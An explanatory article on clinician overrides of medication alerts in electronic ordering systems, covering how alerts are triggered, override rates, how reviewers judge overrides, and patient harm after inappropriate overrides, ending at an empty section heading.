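# Clinician overrides of clinical decision support and alert fatigue

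## How a clinical alert is triggered, shown and answered

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses a patient's record to give a clinician advice or warnings about that patient. Much of it runs inside computerized provider order entry (CPOE), the part of the electronic health record where clinicians order drugs and tests. When doctors wrote prescriptions on paper, a pharmacist or nurse might spot a problem hours later. With electronic ordering, software can compare the order with the patient's record and warn the doctor before the order is sent.

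Clinicians can override most of these warnings, or alerts, meaning they can go ahead despite them. They override the great majority of order-entry alerts, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Leaving the decision to clinicians makes sense because records have gaps, rules are general, and the clinician has usually met the patient. The software should catch the clinician's slips, and the clinician should catch the software's false alarms. But an override is a check on the software only if the clinician reads the alert and weighs it, and a doctor who has closed forty pointless alerts since breakfast may close the next one by reflex, without reading it.

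### One prescription, step by step

A 78-year-old woman, for example, has taken warfarin for years because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. Warfarin slows clotting by interfering with vitamin K. Too little puts her at risk of a stroke and too much can cause bleeding, so her clinic regularly measures her INR, a number that rises as blood clots more slowly. Her target is between 2 and 3. She is now in hospital with a urinary infection, and a doctor decides to prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, give two likely ways in which this drug strengthens warfarin's effect: it inhibits the enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K. Her INR may rise over the following days.

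*The anatomy of decision support during inpatient care provider order entry (CPOE)* (Miller, Waitman and colleagues, 2005) describes WizOrder, a system that Vanderbilt University Medical Center developed for its own wards. The doctor logs in, selects the patient, types the first letters of the drug's name and picks it from a list. New orders stay on an electronic scratchpad and don't reach the pharmacy until the doctor finalizes the session, so a warning could appear at several points. WizOrder checks for allergies and interactions at the earliest point, right after the doctor picks a drug and before the questions about dose, route and frequency. Otherwise the doctor might spend a minute or two building an order before learning that the patient cannot have the drug. Miller and colleagues also relay the argument that warnings should come later, because clinicians who must first commit to a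 plan rely less on the software and have a chance to notice the mistake themselves.

At that moment the software compares the antibiotic with the patient's current drugs, recorded allergies, age and latest kidney results. The rules usually come from outside the hospital. Most US hospitals installed a commercial medication knowledge base, a database of drug facts and the logic that triggers alerts (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, 2026). One entry pairs the antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, with warfarin. Both drugs are on her list, so the rule matches.

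The entry also carries a severity level, and local settings determine how alerts at that level are displayed. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes the settings at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, which uses a commercial system called Meona. Meona contains 19 checks and grades its alerts as severe, medium or low. Before the system went live, a team from several professions reviewed the checks. They let four interrupt the prescriber, made three available only at the click of a button, and switched off the other twelve.

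In this case a window opens over the order. It names the two drugs and the danger, and typically lets the doctor cancel the order, change it or go ahead, sometimes with a menu of override reasons. The doctor could cancel and choose an antibiotic that interacts less with warfarin. She could keep the antibiotic, lower the warfarin dose and order an INR test. Or she could override the alert and leave both drugs as they are.

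Overriding is a defensible answer here. The US warfarin label, which NDCList reproduces, calls for close INR monitoring whenever a patient starts or stops any antibiotic, but does not tell doctors to withhold antibiotics. Lynn Oertel, a nurse specialist in the anticoagulation service at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Harvard Health that a small rise in INR during two or three days of preventive antibiotics before dental work may not worry her team. If the INR climbs while a patient takes a common broad-spectrum antibiotic, the team has to decide whether to cut the warfarin dose. A doctor who overrides the alert and orders an INR test for two days later has therefore done what the alert is meant to prompt, but the log records that override the same way as one by a doctor who dismissed the alert without reading it.

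WizOrder can show a second warning for this patient if the doctor starts warfarin without ordering an INR test. It waits until the doctor closes the session, because the doctor may be about to order the test, and Miller and colleagues found that clinicians resent reminders to do what they already intend.

The order then goes to the pharmacy. *Physicians’ acceptance of pharmacists’ interventions in daily hospital practice* (Zaal, den Haak and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine at a Dutch university hospital. After the prescriber had seen the pop-ups, pharmacy technicians checked a set of the alerts using written local procedures. If an interaction only required giving the two drugs at different hours, the technicians arranged this with the nurse. They passed more serious interactions to a pharmacist, who reviewed the case and, if the problem looked relevant, usually telephoned the prescriber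 with a recommendation. On the ward, the nurse has to acknowledge the new order and later brings the tablets to the bedside. WizOrder shows beds with unacknowledged urgent orders in red on a map of the ward. In a hospital, at least two other people may therefore still question the prescription after the prescriber has overridden the alert.

### The main types of medication alert

The warning in this example is a drug interaction alert, which warns that two medicines may be harmful together. *OntoPharma* (2022), a paper on a decision support system of the same name, describes how such checks work. To find interactions, the software looks at the codes of all the drugs on the patient's list and counts a pair only if the two courses overlap in time. An allergy alert fires when the new drug appears in the patient's allergy history, either by name or as a member of a class. Because of the class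 entries, one old note about penicillin can trigger a warning for every drug in the family.

Duplicate alerts fire when a patient is already on the same drug or another with the same effect. The duplicate may be an error or a planned switch from a drip to tablets. Dose alerts may require adding up doses across orders. If a patient gets 1,000 mg of acetaminophen by vein every eight hours and another doctor adds 500 mg by mouth every eight hours, neither order looks excessive, but together they come to 4,500 mg a day, above the usual adult maximum of 4,000 mg. OntoPharma therefore adds up doses across routes, but it leaves out drugs taken only "as needed", so the true total can be higher.

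Kidney alerts compare the daily dose with the latest estimate of how fast the patient's kidneys filter blood, because many drugs build up when filtration slows. The Dutch hospital ran this check as a separate rule. If filtration fell below 50 ml per minute and the rule flagged the patient, a pharmacist reviewed all of that patient's medication orders. Age alerts cover drugs that are unsuitable for children or for older people. Commercial databases also screen for pregnancy, existing diseases and genes, according to Co and colleagues.

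These checks differ in how much patient data they use. *The support of medication reviews in hospitalised patients* distinguishes basic alerts, which use fairly simple algorithms and a drug database, from advanced alerts, which combine medication data with laboratory values. A basic interaction rule for warfarin, for example, produces the same alert whether the patient's INR is 2.1 or 4.8.

### Interruptive, passive and blocking alerts

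An interruptive alert stops clinicians' work until they answer it, while a passive alert appears without stopping them. Miller and colleagues at Vanderbilt rank types of decision support by how much they disrupt work. At the least disruptive end, the order screen shows a child's weight beside the dosing guideline, or the latest electrolyte levels beside an order for intravenous fluid. Links to reference material and step-by-step prompts are more disruptive. Pop-ups that require a response are near the most disruptive end, and the team would reserve them for the most severe dangers.

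A passive alert can appear without anyone requesting it. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes a plug-in for family doctors' records that runs whenever the doctor opens a record, adds a laboratory result, changes a medicine or registers a diagnosis. The plug-in sends the recent data to a server, which checks them against its rules, and the feedback appears without delaying the consultation.

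A hard stop blocks the order, either completely or until a third party, such as a pharmacist, approves it. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions also applies the term to alerts that only require the clinician to accept the advice or explain the override. These differ from a true hard stop because the prescriber can still go ahead without anyone else's approval by typing a reason.

### Alerts that come from a risk score

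All the alerts described so far follow simple rules. An event in the record prompts the software to test whether a condition is met. Deterioration alerts, which warn that a hospital patient may soon become critically ill, often use a score instead. The software combines heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, laboratory results and other data into a single number, which some systems recalculate every few minutes. It sends an alert when the number crosses a threshold. Many alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, work this way.

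When a risk score triggers an alert, there is no order on the screen to cancel or correct, and the alert may reach a doctor by pager while she is examining someone else. Overriding it means dismissing it or leaving it unanswered. She can look up a warning about combining warfarin with a particular antibiotic, but with a score of 62 she has to work out for herself what is wrong with the patient, if anything. The alert threshold is a choice, and lowering it flags more of the patients in danger but also more of those who are fine.

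Three measures describe that trade-off. The counts below come from an invented example of 1,000 hospital patients on one day, 20 of whom later become critically ill.

| | Becomes critically ill | Does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients in danger for whom the alert fires, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients not in danger for whom it does not fire, here 882 of 980, or 90%. An alert is true if the danger it warns of is real. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, here 16 of 114, or 14%. The alerts clinicians receive are all in the top row, and about six in seven of them are false.

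The PPV is low mostly because the event is rare. On a sicker ward, where 200 of 1,000 patients were in danger, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a PPV of 67%. The hospital could also raise the threshold. If the alert then fired for 12 of the original 20 patients in danger and 49 of the other 980, PPV would rise to 20%, but the number of missed patients would double from four to eight.

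To calculate PPV for medication alerts, someone must first decide which alerts count as true. Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, treat PPV as a proxy for clinical relevance. The pharmacists in Erlangen judged separately whether each alert they reviewed was correct and whether it mattered for the patient. Candesartan, a blood pressure drug, and spironolactone, a diuretic, can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, so a warning about the pair is correct. If the patient's potassium was normal, the pharmacists rated the alert not relevant. A stricter reviewer might object that a normal result on the second day of treatment does not rule out a high one on the tenth. PPV therefore depends on which criterion the reviewers use and how far ahead they look. It also can't be inferred from the override rate, because a doctor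 may rightly override a true alert and manage the danger by other means, as with the INR test.

### Why drug databases contain so many warnings

Interaction databases are large partly because there are so many drugs. The developers of Sfinx, an interaction database used in Sweden and Finland, set out to be restrictive so that their system would not signal too often. It still holds more than 20,000 possibly interacting pairs drawn from 1,427 substances, according to *Development and pilot testing of PHARAO*, and its compilers often found it hard to decide where to draw the line. Other databases are less restrictive. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) explains that some list every molecule in a drug class while others select, and that compilers rely on a mixture of published studies, product labels, unpublished company data and reports of harm after a drug went on sale.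 The warfarin label, for example, calls for monitoring with any antibiotic, so a compiler who follows it has to enter every antibiotic, even though the label also states that studies of warfarin levels in the blood found no consistent effect.

The entry for a drug pair contains nothing about the patient's INR, the length of the course, any test the doctor has already planned, or whether the patient has taken both drugs together before without trouble. Better rules can use some patient information. For instance, PSNet suggests linking alerts about kidney-damaging drugs to kidney results, so that they fire only for patients at high risk. This requires a recent result in the record, in a form the software can read.

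Fear of liability also encourages vendors to include more alerts. Ridgely and Greenberg, in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), report that vendors' lawyers were warning them that an interaction missing from the list could become the focus of a lawsuit. An unnecessary warning carries no comparable risk for the vendor. Yet Ridgely and Greenberg found practically no case law on the subject. Some vendors also wrote contracts that barred hospitals from changing severity levels. Hospitals can now often choose which alerts to use, as Erlangen did, but the database that Co and colleagues examined shows every possible alert by default. Excess alerts also create a legal risk for prescribers, because the system records the warnings they ignore and a patient's lawyer could use that record as evidence against them.

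## How often medication alerts are overridden, and how often rightly

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Some research teams also reviewed patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were justified. The share they judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

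Felisberto and colleagues (2024), in *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, pooled 16 studies of the same type of alert and found an override rate of 90%. The 95% confidence intervals of the two pooled rates, 73.0% to 86.7% and 85% to 95%, barely overlap. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a pooled rate depends on which studies are included when the hospitals are very different. Felisberto and colleagues report an I² of 100%, which estimates that practically all the variation between studies comes from real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't use either figure to predict its own override rate.

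Override rates were as high, and varied as widely, twenty years ago. A 2006 review of early studies by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 later studies and found a range of 46.2% to 96.2%. The software had changed considerably between the two reviews. Many early studies came from hospitals where researchers had built and tuned their own systems, whereas most US hospitals now use vendors' products that fit local conditions less closely, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*.

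### Differences between types of alert

Two studies by Karen Nanji, an anesthetist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues break the figures down by type of alert. The first followed outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. About two million orders set off 157,483 alerts, or one for every 13, and clinicians overrode 52.6% of the alerts. Reviewers examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The second study covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate.

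Both averages combine alerts that have little in common. The table lists five types of alert and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate for each. The outpatient figures for duplicate, formulary and age alerts come from the review by Poly and colleagues. A formulary alert suggests switching to a drug on the preferred list.

| Type of alert | Outpatients | Inpatients |
|---|---:|---:|
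| Patient allergy | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Formulary substitution | 57% | 82.5% |
| Age | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% |

Doctors who override an allergy alert often have information that the software lacks. The patient may have since taken the drug without a reaction, or the risk of a cross-reaction between two related drugs may be low. Doctors are more likely to learn something new from a kidney alert, because it is based on a laboratory result they may have missed. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, cite a network in which problem lists recorded poor kidney function for only 4.7% of the patients who had it.

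Cho and colleagues studied 4,120 outpatient kidney alerts issued over three years. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them, and reviewers approved only 29.4% of the overrides they examined. In most of the approved cases, the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly below the drug's threshold or was close to it. Of the 584 prescribers who received a kidney alert, 40 received almost half of all the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs. Reviewers approved 28.4% of these 40 prescribers' overrides, only slightly less than the 31.6% they approved for the comparison group.

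### How reviewers judge an override

Research teams use similar methods to judge whether overrides were appropriate. A log may hold millions of alerts and charts take time to read, so teams draw a sample. They write criteria for each type of alert, test them on trial cases and revise them. Two reviewers, often a pharmacist and a physician, judge cases independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person.

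*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) gives unusually detailed criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate. The study covered drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. A committee had already cut the database to about 5,000 rules to remove false alarms, but prescribers still overrode 60.2% of the alerts. In a first pass, the reviewers rejected overrides of combinations they considered too dangerous, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply. They accepted most others, including interactions with eye drops, ear drops and skin creams. By this standard, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate.

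A second review checked whether the prescribers had done what their stated reasons implied. A prescriber who had promised to monitor the patient needed to have ordered the test within three days for methotrexate or three weeks for an INR. "Patient has already tolerated combination" counted only if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed. (A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug, and the level in the blood settles after about five of them.) Of the 338 overrides, 214 passed. The share of good overrides in this sample is 68% if follow-up is not required and 43% if it is.

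The share of overrides judged appropriate depends as much on whose overrides are sampled as on the criteria used. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so their percentages may not apply to other prescribers. Cho and colleagues deliberately took two thirds of their sample from high-frequency overriders. Both designs suit a hospital that wants to know which prescribers to talk to, but neither directly estimates the rate for all prescribers.

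Teams usually report how well their reviewers agreed as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "appropriate". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer judges 90% of overrides appropriate, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44 despite the high agreement. A low kappa may therefore mean only that nearly all the cases fall into one category.

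In the studies that Poly and colleagues examined, kappas for agreement between reviewers ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. These high values show that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. Cho and colleagues revised their criteria until reviewers agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases, which made good agreement on later cases likely even if the criteria were wrong.

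Reviewers also depend on what clinicians wrote down. A doctor may have had a sound reason for an override without recording it, and Cho and colleagues sometimes could not find evidence that a patient had tolerated a drug, even when they judged the override appropriate. The more common gap is that most teams review only overrides. If a mistaken alert leads a doctor to cancel a drug the patient needed, the alert is logged as a success and no one reviews the chart.

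### Relevant alerts and right responses

Reviewers may approve an override because the alert was irrelevant to that patient, or because the clinician dealt with a valid warning in another way, as when the doctor in the warfarin example orders an INR test. In 2012 McCoy and colleagues proposed a framework for judging the alert and the response separately. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, applied it to medication alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts. They counted an alert as relevant if it suited the patient's condition and helped the physician with the order. The table shows the framework's four outcomes, with the counts from Seoul.

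| | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert** | Success: 13 | Nonadherence: 15 |
| **Irrelevant alert** | Justifiable override: 340 | Unintended adverse consequence: 8 |

In the six remaining cases the alert was irrelevant and the reviewers could not decide whether the response was right.

Of the 382 alerts, 28 (7.3%) were relevant. Physicians responded correctly to 353 (92.4%), but dismissing every alert unread would have been correct for at least 348 (91%), because nearly all the alerts deserved dismissal. The physicians responded correctly to 13 of the 28 relevant alerts.

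These are small numbers, and the reviewers often disagreed at first. Kappa was 0.47 for relevance and 0.28 for the response, partly because the counts were lopsided. The team also chose alerts for the 20 drugs whose warnings physicians overrode most often, assuming these would be the least relevant, and left out interaction alerts. The 7.3% is therefore probably lower than the figure for all the department's alerts.

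Park and colleagues also found that alert logs can undercount overrides. The alerts in Seoul were passive, so physicians could proceed without responding. The team reviewed the charts for 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as followed, and found that many physicians had dropped the order and then entered the same one again. Counting a repeat within 48 hours as an override brought the total to 355 of 382 (92.9%), including at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed. An earlier study by the same team, based only on the log, had reported an override rate of 61.9%. Part of the increase comes from the choice of often-overridden drugs, and possibly from a change of database, but any hospital that counts a deleted order as an accepted warning risks the same undercount.

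Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, report on a sample of 307 overridden alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Reviewers judged that 80% of the alerts had appeared appropriately and that physicians had overridden 79% appropriately. The share of appropriate alerts was eleven times that in the Korean study, but the difference may partly reflect the standards used. In Riyadh an alert counted as appropriate if it fired according to its own rule, while in Seoul it had to matter to the patient. Physicians can be right to override an alert that meets only the Riyadh standard. Bauer and colleagues assessed the two standards separately in Erlangen.

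At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95.2% of about 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts each. Four in five alerts warned of duplicate drugs, some because of how physicians had to enter doses. For instance, there is no nine-milligram warfarin tablet, so a physician prescribing that dose had to select several strengths, which the software could flag as duplicates.

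Without the duplicate alerts, clinicians in Riyadh would have seen about 900,000 alerts instead of 4.4 million. The override rate would have been slightly higher, at 97%, because they overrode the other alerts more often than the duplicates. A hospital could therefore remove most of its alerts without lowering its override rate.

### Why override rates differ so much

Some alerts are overridden much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examines warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and meloxicam at Sanford Health, a US health system. Some people carry variants of a gene called CYP2C9 that slow the breakdown of these drugs, which can build up and cause side effects such as stomach bleeding. The alert fires only if a genetic test has found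 such a variant. It explains the danger, selects the option to remove the drug by default, and offers naproxen, another anti-inflammatory, instead. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%.

Acceptance depended heavily on the patient's history, though. Clinicians accepted 96.1% of the alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for one of these drugs, but 25.1% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. The wording and the genetic risk were the same, but a doctor renewing a prescription has some evidence that the patient can take the drug. Nobody reviewed whether those overrides were right. Side effects from long use can take years to appear, so a patient who has felt well on meloxicam so far may still be at risk. Accepting the alert could have drawbacks too, since the most common response was to remove the painkiller without ordering another.

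The override rate can also depend on how researchers count postponed alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a warning about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease that fired 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 742 times and chose "remind me next visit" 182 times. The override rate is 60% if postponed alerts count as shown but not overridden, 70% if they are left out, and 74% if they count as overridden.

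Repeat firing also raises the override rate, but less visibly. The Sanford alerts could appear when a clinician entered an order and again when the clinician signed it. In a hypothetical group of ten doctors, five cancel the drug at the first warning and never see the second, while the other five override both. The log then shows 15 alerts and 10 overrides, a rate of 67%, although only half the doctors went ahead with the drug.

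Override rates also depend on which severity levels a study counts. The 60.2% that Slight and colleagues found in the Boston practices covers only the middle of three levels, because the most serious alerts could not be overridden and the least serious did not interrupt anyone. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 0.99% at the reminder level. About 3% of flagged prescriptions therefore went through at the mandatory level, compared with about 99% at the reminder level.

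The share of overrides that reviewers approve depends heavily on local criteria. For kidney alerts, reviewers approved 12% of overrides in the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, and 29.4% in a study by Cho, Nanji and others of outpatient alerts from the same three years. Reviewers approved 87.5% in an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include. Patients and software differed between the clinics and intensive care, but those differences can hardly explain the gap between the two outpatient figures.

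The Saudi study by Alsaidan and colleagues has a similar gap between its pilot and its main review. In the pilot, reviewers judged 59% of 92 randomly chosen alerts appropriately overridden. In the main sample the figure was 79%. A change in the criteria, which the team used the pilot to develop, seems a more likely reason for the rise than the sampling method. The main sample took similar numbers from most types of alert, which gave rare types far more weight than they have in practice, but weighting the results by the actual number of overrides of each type would raise the figure further, to about 87%. That weighted figure is uncertain because 37 duplicate alerts represent more than three million.

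### Three hospitals with the same override rate

The override rate is easy to calculate from a log, and Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that it is among the measures researchers use most. Suppose three hospitals each show 1,000 alerts, and clinicians at each hospital override 900 of them. For simplicity, assume that clinicians should always follow a relevant alert.

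| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant, followed | 95 | 60 | 10 |
| Relevant, overridden | 5 | 340 | 90 |
| Irrelevant, overridden | 895 | 560 | 810 |
| Irrelevant, followed | 5 | 40 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 99% | 62% | 90% |
| Share of relevant alerts followed | 95% | 15% | 10% |

Override rates alone would not distinguish Hospital A from Hospital B. The software at Hospital A is poor, and only one alert in ten is relevant, but the clinicians are excellent and pick out nearly all the relevant ones. Hospital B has much better software, with 400 relevant alerts in 1,000, but its clinicians override 340 of those 400.

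Hospital C has the same software as Hospital A, but its clinicians follow one alert in ten at random. A review of their overrides would still find 90% of them right, because most of the alerts were irrelevant. Hospital C scores far higher than Hospital B on that measure, though its clinicians follow an even smaller share of the relevant alerts.

The measure in the last row distinguishes good practice from bad, but a hospital can calculate it only by reviewing alerts that clinicians followed as well as those they overrode. The reviewers in Seoul did this and found 28 relevant alerts among 382 cases. At that rate, a hospital would have to review nearly 1,400 cases to see how its clinicians handle 100 relevant alerts.

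## Patient harm after overridden medication alerts

Most studies of overrides assess only whether reviewers think the clinician was right. Of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, only five also looked for adverse drug events (ADEs), which are injuries caused by a medicine. All five found more ADEs after overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate. Three of the five were conducted in the intensive care units of one hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston.

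### Injuries in six intensive care units

The broadest of the three studies, by Wong and colleagues, ran in six units from July 2016 to April 2017. The software showed clinicians 24,231 alerts about doses, allergies, drug interactions, kidney function and drugs unsuitable for older people. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of the alerts. The override rate was above 80% for every type except the age alerts, where it was 2.3%, possibly because those alerts fitted the individual patient best.

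The researchers selected 2,448 overrides of alerts that were frequent or warned of serious harm. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of these overrides appropriate. In 1,636 cases the patient received the drug, and a reviewer searched the chart for the kind of injury the alert had warned about. Two other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, assessed how likely the drug was to have caused any injury found.

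Researchers counted 56 adverse drug events (ADEs). The published rates are 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of an ADE were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14).

The reviewers were sure of the cause in only four of the 56 cases. Three of those were allergy cases, such as a flushing reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The reviewers rated the other 52 as "potential" because something else could have caused the harm. For instance, a patient in intensive care may become delirious from a sedative or from the illness itself.

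Of the 56 adverse drug events, 36 were QTc readings above 500 milliseconds. The QTc is the time the heart muscle takes to discharge and recharge with each beat, adjusted for heart rate. Many drugs lengthen it, and a long QTc raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The researchers counted every reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse drug event, but they acknowledge that other teams might not. A reading that high is a good reason to change a prescription, though most patients who have one never develop the dangerous rhythm.

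The one life-threatening event involved a patient whose QTc on admission was 535 milliseconds, already above the study's limit. The patient took ritonavir, an antiviral that slows the breakdown of many other medicines, and was receiving quetiapine for agitation. A clinician added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, and overrode the warning about combining it with ritonavir. The patient developed ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that pumps no blood, and died a few days later. The reviewers considered it possible that the drugs were responsible. But cancelling the trazodone would have removed only one of several risks, because quetiapine can also lengthen the QTc and the patient's was already long on admission.

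### How many injuries followed appropriate overrides

The two published rates seem to imply that most of the injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists approved. If the rates applied to all 1,636 orders that reached patients, a total of 56 injuries would be possible only if about 81 of those orders were inappropriate. About 43 of the injuries would then have followed approved overrides, so preventing every inappropriate override would have prevented at most about 13 injuries.

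That calculation fails because the published rates are unweighted averages of the rates for the five alert types. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reproduces the rate for each type, as shown in the table.

| Type of alert | ADEs per 100 inappropriate overrides | ADEs per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
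| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Age | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Plain average | 16.5 | 2.74 |

A plain average gives the sample's 41 dose overrides as much weight as its roughly 1,800 interaction overrides. The kidney figure of 30.8 probably comes from four injuries among 13 orders.

The rates for each type imply that at least half of the 56 injuries followed inappropriate overrides. The exact number depends on how many of the appropriately overridden kidney orders reached patients. If two thirds did, as in the sample as a whole, about 34 injuries followed inappropriate overrides and 22 followed appropriate ones. The weighted rates would then be roughly 13 per 100 for inappropriate overrides and 2 per 100 for appropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were therefore followed by injury more often in these data, though about two in five injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists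 judged appropriate.

The published 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 4.63 to 7.71, is too narrow for so few injuries. The usual formula for the standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of injuries in the two groups, and c and d are the numbers of cases without injury. With 56 injuries, the error is smallest when each group has 28, and it is then at least √(1/28 + 1/28), or 0.27. That gives an interval from about 3.6 to 10.4. An interval as narrow as the published one would require about 240 injuries. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 2,448 overrides came from only 712 hospital stays and several could involve the same patient. "Six times" is therefore a rough figure, though chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference.

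### Dose, interaction and kidney alerts

An earlier study in the hospital's intensive care units used its previous, home-grown software. In *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) found seven ADEs among 366 sampled overrides after which the patient received the drug. ADEs were again more likely when the override was a mistake, but seven are too few to estimate how much more likely.

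The third study covered only alerts for doses above the recommended maximum. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, reviewed 1,418 overrides and judged 88.8% appropriate. Among orders that reached the patient, they report 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides (1 event among 20 orders) and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones (10 events among 791 orders), with a p-value below 0.001. But Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for those counts, so the difference could easily be chance.

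In the same study, patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but after only 20 of the 159 inappropriate ones (13%). The researchers suggest that pharmacists, nurses or later prescribers caught many of the bad orders. Fifteen of the overridden orders looked like typing errors, such as an extra zero, which a pharmacist has a good chance of noticing. Harm after an override therefore depends on how well the rest of the hospital checks orders. The same overrides could cause more injuries in a clinic where nobody reviews prescriptions after the doctor signs them.

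In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato, Wong and colleagues (2020) examined about 16,000 alerts for high-priority interactions and found that clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them. Clinicians still overrode 87% of alerts for the most severe interactions, which the hospital had previously designated as hard stops, and reviewers judged only one of those 193 overrides appropriate. Reviewers judged 45.4% of all the overrides they assessed to be appropriate. That figure is low partly because they reviewed every override of the most severe interactions but only a sample of the rest.

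Injuries were still uncommon, at 5.1 per 100 overrides. Among patients who received the drugs, Edrees and colleagues found ADEs after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones, so the risk was about double. The gap was much smaller than in the intensive care study. An override can be inappropriate without leading to injury. Reviewers judged nearly every override of the most severe interactions inappropriate, but they found no injury after about 95% of overrides in the sample.

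EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a study of kidney alerts from a single year at the Brigham. Clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a different dose and all 5,095 that recommended avoiding the drug. Reviewers examined 300 alerts of each kind and decided that only 12.5% of the dose alerts and 29.6% of the avoidance alerts should have appeared. They approved 90.5% of the dose alert overrides and 76.5% of the avoidance alert overrides.

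The reviewers found five adverse drug events in the 600 cases, four of them after inappropriate overrides. About 99 of the 600 overrides were inappropriate, so about 4 in 100 inappropriate overrides were followed by an adverse drug event, compared with about 1 in 500 appropriate ones. With only five injuries, both rates are uncertain. The software gave clinicians little help in finding the alerts that mattered. It did not calculate kidney function, adjust the dose or suggest another drug. After the study, the hospital's technical team changed the settings to reduce the number of alerts.

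### The national cost estimate

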